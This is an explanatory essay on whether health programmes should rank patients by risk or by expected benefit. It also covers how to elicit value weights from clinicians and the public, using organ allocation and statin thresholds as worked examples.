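The Camden Coalition ran a randomised trial of its care programme, not of a way of ranking patients. It recruited 800 hospital patients with at least two long-term illnesses and another admission in the previous six months. Half received the Coalition's help, which included an average of nearly eight home visits from a team of nurses, social workers and health workers. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of this group had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the patients who received usual care. The trial was large enough to rule out a reduction in readmissions of much more than 6 percentage points.

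This shows that very high risk doesn't guarantee a large benefit. It doesn't show that a benefit score would have done better, because the trial didn't test one and found no benefit in any of its planned subgroups. The help may have been too weak for people with such serious problems. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) found lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who participated more in the programme. Some of the researchers worked for the Coalition. Patients with a phone and a stable home would also find it easier both to participate and to stay well, so the result depends on how fully the analysis adjusted for such differences. Since January 2019, the Coalition has been one of several organisations working on help for "rising risk" patients, according to CHCS's *Using an Impactability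 Lens to Refine Care Management Targeting*.

UW Health in Wisconsin began using a benefit score in 2017, with some success. Smith and colleagues tested the score in a later programme by comparing enrolled patients with similar patients who were not enrolled. Enrolled high-risk patients with high benefit scores had 65 fewer unplanned hospital events per 100 people over a year than the comparison group, though the confidence interval ran from 1 to 128. Those with low scores showed no clear effect. Among moderate-risk patients, however, enrolled patients with high scores had 72 more events per 100 than the comparison group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The developers had built the score mainly on high-risk patients in an earlier programme, so a health system that changes its programme or its patients has to test the score again.

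Marafino and colleagues estimated that phone calls after hospital discharge did most for patients whose risk of readmission or death was around 15% to 35%, rather than for those at the highest risk. They used a causal forest to study Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, where staff phoned patients for 30 days after discharge if that risk was at least 25%. Choosing patients by risk, the programme prevented an estimated 1,246 readmissions a year with 39,985 courses of calls. Offering the same number of courses to the fifth of patients with the highest expected benefit at each level of risk would have prevented an estimated 2,478.

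This doubling comes from a model, and much of it depends on people below the 25% cutoff, whom the programme had never called. The researchers had to assume that these people would respond like similar patients above the cutoff. They recommend a trial that randomises patients between the two rankings, which would test the assumption directly.

In medical treatment, the better ranking can depend on the outcome. Inoue describes an analysis of SPRINT, a large US trial of intensive treatment for high blood pressure. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Treating everyone for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit lowered it by 9.36 points. The two rules could treat different numbers of people, so the comparison doesn't directly show how to spend a fixed budget. *Identifying Patients for Intensive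 Blood Pressure Treatment Based on Cognitive Benefit* used the same trial to study dementia and memory problems, and found that expected benefit rose roughly in line with risk before levelling off at the highest risk levels. For that outcome, ranking by risk or by benefit would select many of the same patients.

Benefit is also hard to predict from the amount of data most trials collect. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested both rankings on five randomised trials, ranging from acupuncture for headaches to smaller school classes. Ranking by benefit did significantly better than ranking by risk only in the trial of class sizes. It did much better in all five when the researchers gave the model part of the results in advance, which no real programme can do. A health system with data on a few hundred past patients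 may therefore get a more useful list from a good risk score than from a poor benefit score.

### Passing over the sickest

If the estimates are accurate, ranking by benefit keeps more people out of hospital. In the example programme, calling group A instead of group B means 40 more people are admitted. Those 40 people matter as much as the people in group A, even though nobody can name them in advance.

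The people in group A can reply that they are in the most danger and that the programme offers them nothing. Lewis (2010) concluded that "impactibility models", which identify the patients whom help is most likely to keep out of hospital, could make programmes more efficient but had important implications for equity and access. In a paper for NHS England, *Next Steps for Risk Stratification in the NHS* (2015), Lewis reported that some American organisations gave lower priority to patients they expected to respond poorly, such as people with dementia, mental illness or language barriers. He warned that this would worsen inequalities and might well be unlawful in the UK.

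A patient's low benefit score may be due to a shortcoming in the service. If no nurse speaks the patient's language, a call will achieve little, so an accurate score will be low. The patient then drops down the list, and staff never find out how much an interpreter could have helped. *Heterogeneous associations of a mobile health-based disease management program on uncontrolled hypertension* describes a phone-based programme whose estimated benefits were greatest for people who were younger, didn't smoke and already intended to change their habits. It may have made blood pressure control worse for others. Offering the programme only to people it suits would be sensible, but the rest would still have high blood pressure.

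Benefit ranking can also favour people whom health services have neglected. Inoue and colleagues reanalysed an Oregon experiment that gave some low-income people Medicaid coverage. Coverage had no clear effect on average blood pressure, but it lowered blood pressure in a subgroup with little or no previous health spending. Lewis suggests finding such people more simply, by looking for high-risk patients who are missing a treatment known to work, such as someone with heart failure whose doctor has never offered a beta-blocker. Poor care is more common in deprived areas, so this could narrow inequalities.

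One compromise, meant to protect the sickest, is to rank by benefit only within a high-risk group, as the Washington clinics did. This keeps out healthy people who might gain a little from a call, but the result depends on where the programme sets the risk cutoff. In the example programme, a cutoff of 30% leaves only group A, so ranking by benefit changes nothing. A cutoff of 13% leaves groups A and B, and ranking by benefit gives the calls to group B. Group C misses out under both cutoffs because its recorded risk is 12%, although each call there would avert twice as many admissions as a call to group A.

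Lewis also argues that helping the sickest patients is usually worth the effort, even if it works for only a few of them. In his example, about 77% of people with a high score on an English risk tool would have an unplanned admission within a year. If a call prevented one in ten of those admissions, 100 calls would prevent nearly 8, compared with 6 in group B. The argument fails if calls prevent almost no admissions, as in Camden.

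Another reply is that people who gain little from one kind of help may need a different kind. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* compared two ways of choosing who in China should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Among people aged 40 to 60, those chosen only for their high risk had an average systolic blood pressure of 165 but much lower cholesterol than those chosen only for their expected benefit. Their main problem was high blood pressure, which statins don't treat. Marafino and colleagues similarly suggest specialist or palliative care for patients whom phone calls are unlikely to keep out of hospital. But unless the health system funds and provides that care, these patients simply lose their calls.

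A benefit score also counts only the outcome its developers chose. In the Kaiser data, the forest predicted that calls would make some of the sickest patients more likely to return to hospital. Marafino and colleagues think these readmissions may have been necessary, since nurses told patients which symptoms should bring them back. A programme that ranked people by readmissions averted would stop calling these patients. Medicare's penalties encouraged this kind of ranking in 2016, when a hospital could lose up to 3% of certain payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths.

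A programme can split its calls between groups. The example programme could reserve 200 calls for group A and give the other 800 to group B, which would avert 52 admissions instead of 60. If it reserved the 200 calls for group C instead, it would avert 56 and learn more about people with sparse records.

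## Eliciting weights from clinicians, patients and the public

If the example programme moves 200 calls from group B to group C, it averts four fewer admissions. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much reaching deprived areas matters relative to preventing admissions, and software needs that weight as a number. Once a programme has decided whom it should ask, it can get these weights by several methods, which differ in how hard the questions are and in what the answers mean. Some systems instead infer the weights from managers' written instructions.

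In the worked examples below, the programme has three goals: averting admissions, reaching the sickest people (group A) and reaching people in deprived areas (group C).

### Asking for the numbers

Direct scoring is the simplest method. The organiser lists the goals and asks each person to divide 100 points among them. A nurse might give 50 points to averting admissions, 30 to reaching the sickest and 20 to reaching deprived areas, which become weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This takes a few minutes and needs only paper. But the organiser doesn't tell people how much of each goal is at stake. The nurse may be picturing hundreds of admissions, when the choice of whom to call can change the total by only 40. How the organiser divides up the goals also matters, since splitting one goal into two usually increases its total share of the points.

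Swing weighting deals with the first problem by starting from what the programme could achieve:

1. The organiser works out the worst and best possible result for each goal. The 1,000 calls can avert between 20 and 60 admissions, and can reach between none and all of the people in group A or group C.
2. The respondent imagines a programme with the worst result on every goal and picks the one they would most like to move to its best result. Suppose they pick admissions, which then scores 100.
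3. They score the other improvements against that one. Reaching all of group A seems half as valuable, so it scores 50. Reaching all of group C seems a quarter as valuable and scores 25.
4. The organiser divides each score by the total of 175, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

The programme can now score each way of using its calls. It multiplies each weight by how far the result lies along the scale from worst to best, then adds the products.

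| | Call group A | Call group B | Call group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions averted (weight 0.57) | 20, the worst result | 60, the best result | 40, halfway |
| Reaching the sickest (weight 0.29) | Best | Worst | Worst |
| Reaching deprived areas (weight 0.14) | Worst | Worst | Best |
| Total score | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Group B scores highest. Group C would overtake it if the respondent gave deprived areas more than half the weight they gave admissions. The weighted sum in this example sends every call to a single group, because the thousandth call to a group counts for as much as the first. Someone who thinks each group should get at least a few calls can't express that view with three weights. They would need a formula in which further calls to the same group count for less, or a rule that guarantees each group a minimum.

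### Asking people to choose

A discrete choice experiment asks people which of two options they prefer, because many people can answer that but struggle to put a number on a value. Researchers describe each option by a few attributes, vary the levels systematically, and show every respondent perhaps a dozen pairs. One pair might compare a programme that averts 55 admissions and makes 200 calls to deprived areas with one that averts 45 admissions and makes 700 calls. The researchers then estimate the weights that best explain all respondents' choices.

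They usually assume that people choose the better option more often as the gap between the two grows. If the options have values V₁ and V₂, the chance of choosing the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

Suppose the best-fitting weights are 0.05 for each averted admission and 0.5 for moving all the calls to deprived areas. People would then give up 10 averted admissions for that move (0.5 / 0.05). Calling group B averts 20 more admissions than calling group C, which is worth 1.0, but loses the 0.5 for deprived areas. That leaves B ahead by 0.5, so the model predicts that about 62% of people would choose it. Because each person answers few questions, the method estimates the weights of respondents as a whole better than those of any one person.

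Freedman, Borg and colleagues (2020) used paired choices in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*. Kidney exchanges let donors swap recipients when they don't match the relatives they want to give a kidney to. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers asked members of the public to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and turned the choices into a score for each kind of patient. If one kind scored 1 and another 0.25, the model would predict that 80% of people would favour the first.

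The algorithm used these scores only to break ties, so public opinion could never reduce the number of transplants. It could still change who received them, and in simulations the patients with the lowest scores got a kidney less often. The choices alone can't show whether respondents who gave heavy drinkers lower priority did so because they expected a worse result from the operation or because they blamed the patient.

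### The analytic hierarchy process

In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare goals two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a respondent judges averting admissions twice as important as reaching the sickest and four times as important as reaching deprived areas. The respondent also judges reaching the sickest twice as important as reaching deprived areas. Each row of the table shows how many times as important one goal is as each of the others.

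| | Averting admissions | Reaching the sickest | Reaching deprived areas | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averting admissions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Reaching the sickest | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Reaching deprived areas | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.14 |

Multiplying the three numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 2, 1 and 0.5. Dividing each of these by their total of 3.5 gives the weights, which are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

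Here the first two answers already implied the third, so it served only as a check. Suppose the respondent had instead called deprived areas twice as important as the sickest. The weights become 0.58, 0.18 and 0.23, but no set of weights fits all three answers. Saaty's consistency ratio measures this mismatch on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the average for random answers. These answers score about 0.19, and by convention anything above 0.10 should be reviewed. The organiser can show the respondent the conflict and ask which answer they want to change. The organiser can also check whether the conflict affects the result. With the new weights, group C's score rises from 0.43 to 0.52, but group B still scores highest at 0.58.

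Even consistent answers can be hard to interpret, because with this method respondents judge how much more important one goal is than another, usually without being told how many admissions or people are involved. The weights match those from swing weighting only because the example was built to make them match.

### Letting each answer choose the next question

Adaptive methods ask fewer questions by skipping those whose answers follow from earlier ones. Suppose the programme wants to know how many averted admissions someone would give up to move every call to deprived areas, and the answer lies between 0 and 40. It first offers a choice between 60 averted admissions with no calls to deprived areas and 40 with all calls there. If the person picks the first option, they would give up fewer than 20, so the next choice is between 60 and 50. If they then pick 50, the third choice is between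 60 and 45. Three answers narrow the range from 40 to 5.

With six goals there are five such exchange rates to find at once, so the software keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and picks a question that will rule out many of them. An early wrong answer can misdirect the later questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested several adaptive methods on simulated people who sometimes answered wrongly. The paper's own method needed about as many questions as the most efficient alternative, but its error was 30% lower.

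### How the US transplant network asked

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States, has used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to develop its policies. In 2018 it began replacing its categories of patients with a single points score, under a system called continuous distribution. Each patient is rated on several attributes, such as urgency or distance from the donor, and the network multiplies each rating by a weight. According to Alcorn's *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP*, the network ran AHP exercises for lungs, kidneys and pancreases first and planned others for livers and hearts.

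*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results of the kidney exercise, which ran from January to March 2022. Anyone could take part online, and 431 people did. About 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients or their families, and 1% came from the general public or had some other connection. They compared eight attributes in 28 pairs. Each attribute appeared as a type of patient, such as one who can no longer have dialysis or one who lives a short drive from the donor's hospital.

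Respondents ranked medical urgency first and placement efficiency, represented by the nearby patient, last. They strongly preferred the urgent patient to one whom the kidney would suit for many years, and they also put children and hard-to-match patients ahead of the latter. Weights varied between professional and patient groups, and people within each group disagreed, so many comparisons ended close to a tie. One respondent wrote that anyone who had once donated a kidney "wins every time", while another opposed any priority for urgency because hospitals could game it.

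Some respondents noted that a child would normally be expected to live a long time with a new kidney, so a choice between a child and a patient expected to live a long time did not fully separate age from life expectancy. When two attributes overlap like this, adding up their points can count one advantage twice.

Larkin told the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and the committee treated it as a starting point. Temple (2025) reports in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* that the kidney and pancreas committees used the responses to set initial weights, which they sent for computer simulation in spring 2022. They then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who reversed the process. The kidney committee first wrote down the results it wanted for each of ten attributes, such as equal access for people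 with different levels of antibodies, and the researchers then searched for the weights that came closest to producing those results.

Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) write in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* that the field's tools had changed little since computer simulation arrived in 1995. An optimiser can search far more policies than a committee could have simulated one at a time, and members can see how much each extra point for one attribute takes away from the others. But the search moved the policy further from the public's answers. Three of the ten objectives were to keep priority roughly the same as under the existing rules, and until 2023 the project's main aim was to change systems with little disruption.

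In September 2023 the network's board told the committee to reduce both the number of donated kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of order. A kidney goes out of order when an organ procurement organisation, which recovers donated organs and offers them to hospitals, skips people higher on the list. The committee then considered giving nearby patients more points. Respondents had ranked nearness last, but they had compared a nearby patient with a distant one without being asked to weigh the distant patient's chance of a kidney against the risk of wasting it.

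Work on lung allocation got further. The network picked six attributes in 2019 and 2020, according to *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), which shows that giving urgency more weight can be enough to change which patient comes first. The lung committee also explored trade-offs with an optimisation tool, described in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, and the new score took effect on March 9, 2023. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in early studies.

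The network's board has since used its emergency powers to change the weights. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had found that more lungs had gone to patients out of order since 2023, according to its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) says the aim of the change was to place lungs more efficiently and cut travel. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity, objects in *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* that the board reduced the points for height, antibodies and blood type, which make some patients hard to match, against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. The public could comment only after the change, until July 3, 2026.

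HRSA's evidence shows that the problem grew after the new score began, but not that the weights caused it. Kidneys, which were still allocated under the old rules, also went out of order more often. One comment on HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes a "dramatic rise".

Work on the other organs has stopped. HRSA reports in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it directed the network to pause related policy development until it had dealt with organs being allocated out of order. The kidney score was still unfinished, and the pause presumably covers livers and hearts too, since neither had moved to the new system. In March 2025, one person waiting for a transplant begged the network to keep going, because it had worked on the proposal for years "while patients continue to wait".

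### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues think the network asked the wrong kind of question. A person can know that they want fewer deaths on the waiting list without knowing how many points for urgency would achieve that. Their heart transplant study therefore asked people to compare the yearly results of two hypothetical national policies, rather than to choose which patient should go first. It then used a computer to find a policy that would produce the results they preferred.

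Respondents compared pairs of policies on six results: the years of life gained per donated heart, the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list, the share who receive a heart within a year, the transplant rate for people from poor areas, the transplant rate for people who are hard to match, and the distance each heart travels. In one pair, the second policy gained 0.7 more years per heart and raised one-year survival on the list from 53.5% to 67.4%, but lowered the transplant rate for people from poor areas from 62.6% to 57.2%. Respondents could choose either policy or say it was too close to call.

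Twenty-six people from academic communities finished, answering about 40 questions each. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each person's answers, then averaged the sets.

| Result | Average weight | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplants within a year of joining the list | 0.12 | 0.09 |
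| Transplant rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for people from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Everyone then answered ten more questions as a test, and each person's weights predicted 75.8% of their answers. Most of the errors occurred when the two policies were nearly tied. When the researchers ignored errors where the policies scored within 0.1 of each other, agreement rose to 91.2%.

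A weighted sum can't capture a rule such as "never let survival fall below 80%". To see whether this mattered, the researchers gave language models the earlier answers of the 13 people who had also explained their reasons in writing. The best model predicted 79.2% of the 130 test answers and the weights predicted 82.3%, a difference of only about four answers. There was therefore no sign that the weights missed something important that people had written down.

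The researchers then trained a policy to maximise a score based on the average weights and tested it on records of real donors and patients from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score of a plan made with perfect knowledge of every future heart and patient, while the current US rules achieved 66%. The new policy gained 10.1 years of life per heart, compared with 4.5 under the current rules, and raised the transplant rate for people from poor areas from 58.8% to 66.2%.

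A policy that gave each heart to the patient with the most years to gain scored 0.92, so much of this improvement had little to do with the elicited weights. The weights did affect fairness, since the simpler policy gave transplants to only 60.8% of people from poor areas. The simulation also replays what hospitals did under the old rules, but *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), by several of the same researchers, warns that hospitals respond to whatever earns priority. Under the current tiers, some kinds of heart pump move a patient up the list, which gives doctors a reason to use them.

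### What a weight of 0.37 means

The average weights, 0.37 for years of life per heart and 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, suggest that people care somewhat more about years of life, but only over the ranges the study used (5 to 22 years and 50% to 100% survival). The weight of 0.37 is the value of the whole 17-year improvement, so each year is worth 0.37 ÷ 17, or about 0.0218. Each percentage point of survival is worth 0.28 ÷ 50, or 0.0056. An extra year of life per heart is therefore worth about 3.9 percentage points of survival.

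If the range for years of life had been 5 to 12, the same two weights would make each year worth 9.4 points of survival. People should give less weight to a narrower range, which would keep the value of a year the same, but Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. This should affect paired choices with actual numbers, such as those in the heart study, less than questions about importance.

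The kidney exercise had the same problem. Four days after the exercise opened, the network rewrote the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a long flight. People who had already answered may have imagined a shorter trip.

The choice of range also affects headline results. In the heart simulation, every policy kept about 87% of waiting patients alive for a year. Because the survival scale starts at 50%, this adds about 0.21 to each policy's score. If the scale had started at 87% and a percentage point had kept its value, the current rules would score about 0.39 of the ideal instead of 0.66, and the new policy 0.90 instead of 0.95, with no change in anyone's treatment or preferences. The current rules also gained fewer years per heart than the lowest figure in the range, so their score depends on extrapolating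 people's answers beyond it.

In a points system, the rating scale matters as much as the weight. The kidney committee's draft scale for distance, which Temple describes, gave full points within 50 nautical miles, 85% of them at 250 miles and 25% at 500. A patient 500 miles away would therefore lose far more points than one 250 miles away, however important the public considered distance. *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?* criticises a draft in which a close tissue match earned one point and a year of waiting earned 0.1, arguing that the two affect the kidney's survival about equally. A survey of values could not settle that complaint, because it is about facts.

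### Averaging people who disagree

People's individual weights have to be combined, and averaging them can lead to a choice that most of those people would not make. Suppose 100 people weigh only two of the example programme's goals, averting admissions and reaching deprived areas. Sixty give admissions a weight of 0.7, and forty give it 0.2. Group B scores higher than group C whenever the weight on admissions is above two-thirds, so sixty people want the programme to call group B. But the average weight is 0.5, so the programme would make every call to group C.

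A vote would have favored group B, and so would the median weight of 0.7. Averaging lets the forty win because they feel more strongly. Some people will think this is right, since the sixty only slightly prefer group B. But averaging also rewards exaggeration more than taking the median does. A person who wants calls for group C can claim to care about nothing else, and the average will move further toward group C than if they had answered honestly.

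Zilberstein and colleagues chose the average because it maximises the respondents' total satisfaction, and they acknowledge that other rules are possible. Calculating that total requires assuming that every respondent cares the same amount overall. The answers also varied so much that the average tells us little about individuals. For hard-to-match patients, the mean weight was 0.10 and the standard deviation was 0.16. Since no weight can be below zero, many respondents must have given these patients almost no weight while a few gave them a great deal.

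The kidney exercise had to combine the views of groups as well as individuals. Larkin gives one set of results in which every person counts equally, so hospital staff dominate, and another in which each of six groups counts equally. In the second, one member of the public counts for about as much as 65 hospital professionals, and the four or so members of the public supply a sixth of the result. Both versions are defensible, so a committee that chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one it prefers.

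### Whose answers are missing

People who volunteer for these exercises are seldom typical. In the heart study, 26 people finished and 22 gave up partway. More than half of those who finished had a doctorate, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. Twenty-six is a small sample even of people like these. The margin of error runs from about 0.30 to 0.44 for the weight on years of life and from 0.20 to 0.36 for the weight on survival on the waiting list, so another 26 similar people might well put waiting-list survival first. The study is good evidence that the method works on people who are used to tables of figures, but it doesn't show what heart patients want.

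Patients may well have different priorities. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* reports that patients favour allocating kidneys by waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life, which can conflict with getting the most benefit from each organ. Quality of life was not among the eight attributes in the kidney exercise, so recruiting more participants could not have brought it into the results.

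For the example programme, an open online survey would probably get many answers from clinicians, some from group A, whose members see clinicians often, and few from group C. Drawing names at random from the patient list would help, provided the programme offered interpreters and followed up by phone or in person with people who didn't reply. The programme could also decide in advance how much each group's answers will count. A short set of paired choices would suit this survey better than 40 tables of six figures.

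### Whether the answers should bind

The case for following the public's weights closely is that a system must use some weights, and if nobody asks the public, they come from a developer or a payment contract. It is hard to see why either should have a better claim to set them. Binding results also give people a reason to take part. A patient who spends an hour on 28 comparisons and then sees the board shift points in the opposite direction may not take part again.

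One objection is that some preferences shouldn't count. If respondents give heavy drinkers lower priority because they blame them for their illness, a hospital that adopts those weights acts on that blame. US transplant policy must also satisfy federal law, whatever survey respondents prefer. A programme can partly address this by leaving out attributes that it would be wrong to use, but that returns an important decision to whoever writes the questions.

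Another objection is that people may have no settled weights to report. Few have considered how many admissions they would trade for a thousand calls to deprived areas, so they make up an answer, and the wording of the question influences it. Someone may therefore give different weights under direct scoring and swing weighting without having made a mistake in either. People given time to discuss the question with others, as in a citizens' jury, may give answers they would stand by later, but a jury costs far more per person than a survey.

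Both objections are weaker when the decision doesn't depend on exact weights. In the example programme, group B comes first for anyone who gives admissions more weight than reaching the sickest and more than twice the weight of reaching deprived areas. The committee can count how many respondents meet both conditions. If 90% do, it hardly matters whether the average weight on admissions is 0.5 or 0.6. If the figure is 55%, no averaging rule will resolve the disagreement, and the committee has to decide and give its reasons.

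## Setting thresholds and equity weights

Weights specify how much each goal counts, but staff also need a cutoff score for when to act. Choosing that cutoff is also a value judgement, because it means deciding how many needless contacts are acceptable for each useful one.

### The exchange rate in a threshold

Suppose a programme calls everyone with at least a 10% chance of admission. Of ten patients exactly at that cutoff, on average one will be admitted, so calling all ten means one useful contact and nine needless ones. Because the programme calls these patients but not those at slightly lower risk, it treats one useful contact as just enough to justify nine needless ones.

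The same reasoning works for any threshold. If a useful contact is worth g and a needless one costs h, calling a patient with risk p brings an average gain of pg and an average cost of (1 − p)h. At the threshold t the two are equal:

tg = (1 − t)h, so g/h = (1 − t)/t

A threshold of 5% implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as intervening needlessly, and a threshold of 30% implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad. The intensive programme in Wisconsin flagged patients above 13%, which implies a ratio of nearly seven to one, whether or not anyone there intended it. A threshold can also be calculated from a chosen ratio. By the formula in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy should treat anyone whose chance of cancer is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

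People can often answer a practical question more easily than they can name a percentage. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means the doctor's risk threshold is 10%. They think that no patient or doctor could reasonably require a risk above 20% before agreeing to a prostate biopsy, and that a much lower threshold might suit skin cancer, where a biopsy is safer.

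A call counts as useful here if the patient would have gone into hospital without it, even if the call doesn't prevent the admission. The better the help works, the lower the threshold should be. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, so it does more good than harm only for people whose risk is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

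This makes a single risk threshold a poor fit for the example programme. Suppose the programme requires at least one averted admission per 25 calls, so each call must lower the risk by at least 4 percentage points. Calls remove two-fifths of the risk in group B, so the threshold there is 10%, and the group's 15% risk exceeds it. They remove a third of the risk in group C, so the threshold is 12%, which equals the group's risk. In group A they remove only a twentieth, so the threshold is 80%, twice the group's actual risk. A 12% threshold for everybody would include group A along with the other two.

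### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used this exchange rate to measure whether a model is worth using. Their formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true positives (people the model flags who do have the event) and FP is the number of false positives (people it flags who don't). Vickers and colleagues compare this to a trader who buys in one currency and sells in another, and has to convert the costs before working out the profit.

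Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will be admitted, and that a model flags 200 patients, with 60 true positives and 140 false positives. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 × 1/9, or 0.044. That is equivalent to finding 44 of the 100 patients who will be admitted, with no false positives. Calling everyone finds all 100 but makes 900 needless calls, so its net benefit is 0.100 − 0.900 × 1/9, which is zero.

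| Threshold | Needless contacts worth one useful one | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of calling everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 0.056 | 0.072 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0 | −0.286 |

The model makes the same predictions in every row, but it beats both calling everyone and calling no one only when the threshold is between 5% and 30%. Of the 800 people it leaves unflagged, 40 will be admitted, an average risk of 5%, so with a threshold below 5% it is better to call them too. The people it flags have an average risk of 30%, so with a threshold above 30% it is better to call no one.

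Compared with calling everyone, using the model avoids 760 needless calls but misses 40 people who will be admitted. If missing one of these people counts as much as making nine needless calls, the misses offset 360 of the calls avoided. The net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 400 needless calls.

The example treats the model as a product with a built-in cutoff. A model with an adjustable cutoff would flag more people as the threshold fell, and Vickers and Elkin's "decision curve" plots its net benefit at each threshold. A hospital should decide which thresholds are reasonable before it looks at the curve, so that it can't pick the part that favours the product. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, for example, chose 5% to 30% in advance and showed the rest of the curve only for completeness.

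### The threshold for statins

Medical societies set some thresholds for whole countries. In the United States, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, with other societies, set the risk at which doctors should offer statins to people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* recommends treatment for adults with at least a 5% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and describes it as reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. The main threshold in the previous guideline, from 2018, was 7.5%.

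The societies lowered the threshold from 7.5% to 5% and also adopted a new risk calculator, whose estimates are about 40% to 50% lower according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). The lower threshold is therefore not clear evidence of a change in values, from accepting about 12 needless treatments for each useful one to accepting 19. Someone who scored 7.5% on the old calculator would typically score about 4% on the new one and miss the main threshold. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated the effects from national survey data. Changing the calculator alone would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group who take statins or should be offered them. Lowering the threshold brought back 7.4 million, so the group shrank by 3 million overall.

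Guideline Central gives two reasons for the new thresholds. First, about as many people have a risk of at least 3% on the new calculator as had a risk of at least 5% on the old one, so the new threshold carries over the earlier judgement. Second, in trials of people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms. The second reason is better, though it still depends on how someone weighs a heart attack against years of taking tablets. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, estimate that a moderate dose lowers the risk by 27.5%. At that rate, about 73 people with a 5% risk, or about 121 people with a 3% risk, would have to take statins for ten years for one of them to avoid a heart attack or stroke.

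Under the guideline, statins are also reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with at least a 10% risk over 30 years. Counting this and the other optional criteria, Diao and colleagues found that the group eligible for statins grew by 20.8 million, mostly because of the 30-year rule. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate estimate of nearly 25 million. As with the five-year limit in the UK's liver score, the choice of time period affected more people than the more heavily debated numbers did.

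### When staffing sets the cutoff

A doctor can prescribe statins to everyone above the threshold, but an outreach programme may not have enough nurses to call everyone above its threshold. Suppose the programme in the net benefit example has a threshold of 10% but can call only 100 of the 200 people its model flags. If the 100 with the highest scores include 40 who will be admitted, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.060 × 1/9, or 0.033, instead of 0.044. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the lower figure the "realized net benefit". In one of their examples, an intensive care unit has only three beds, and converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but each mistake then has worse consequences.

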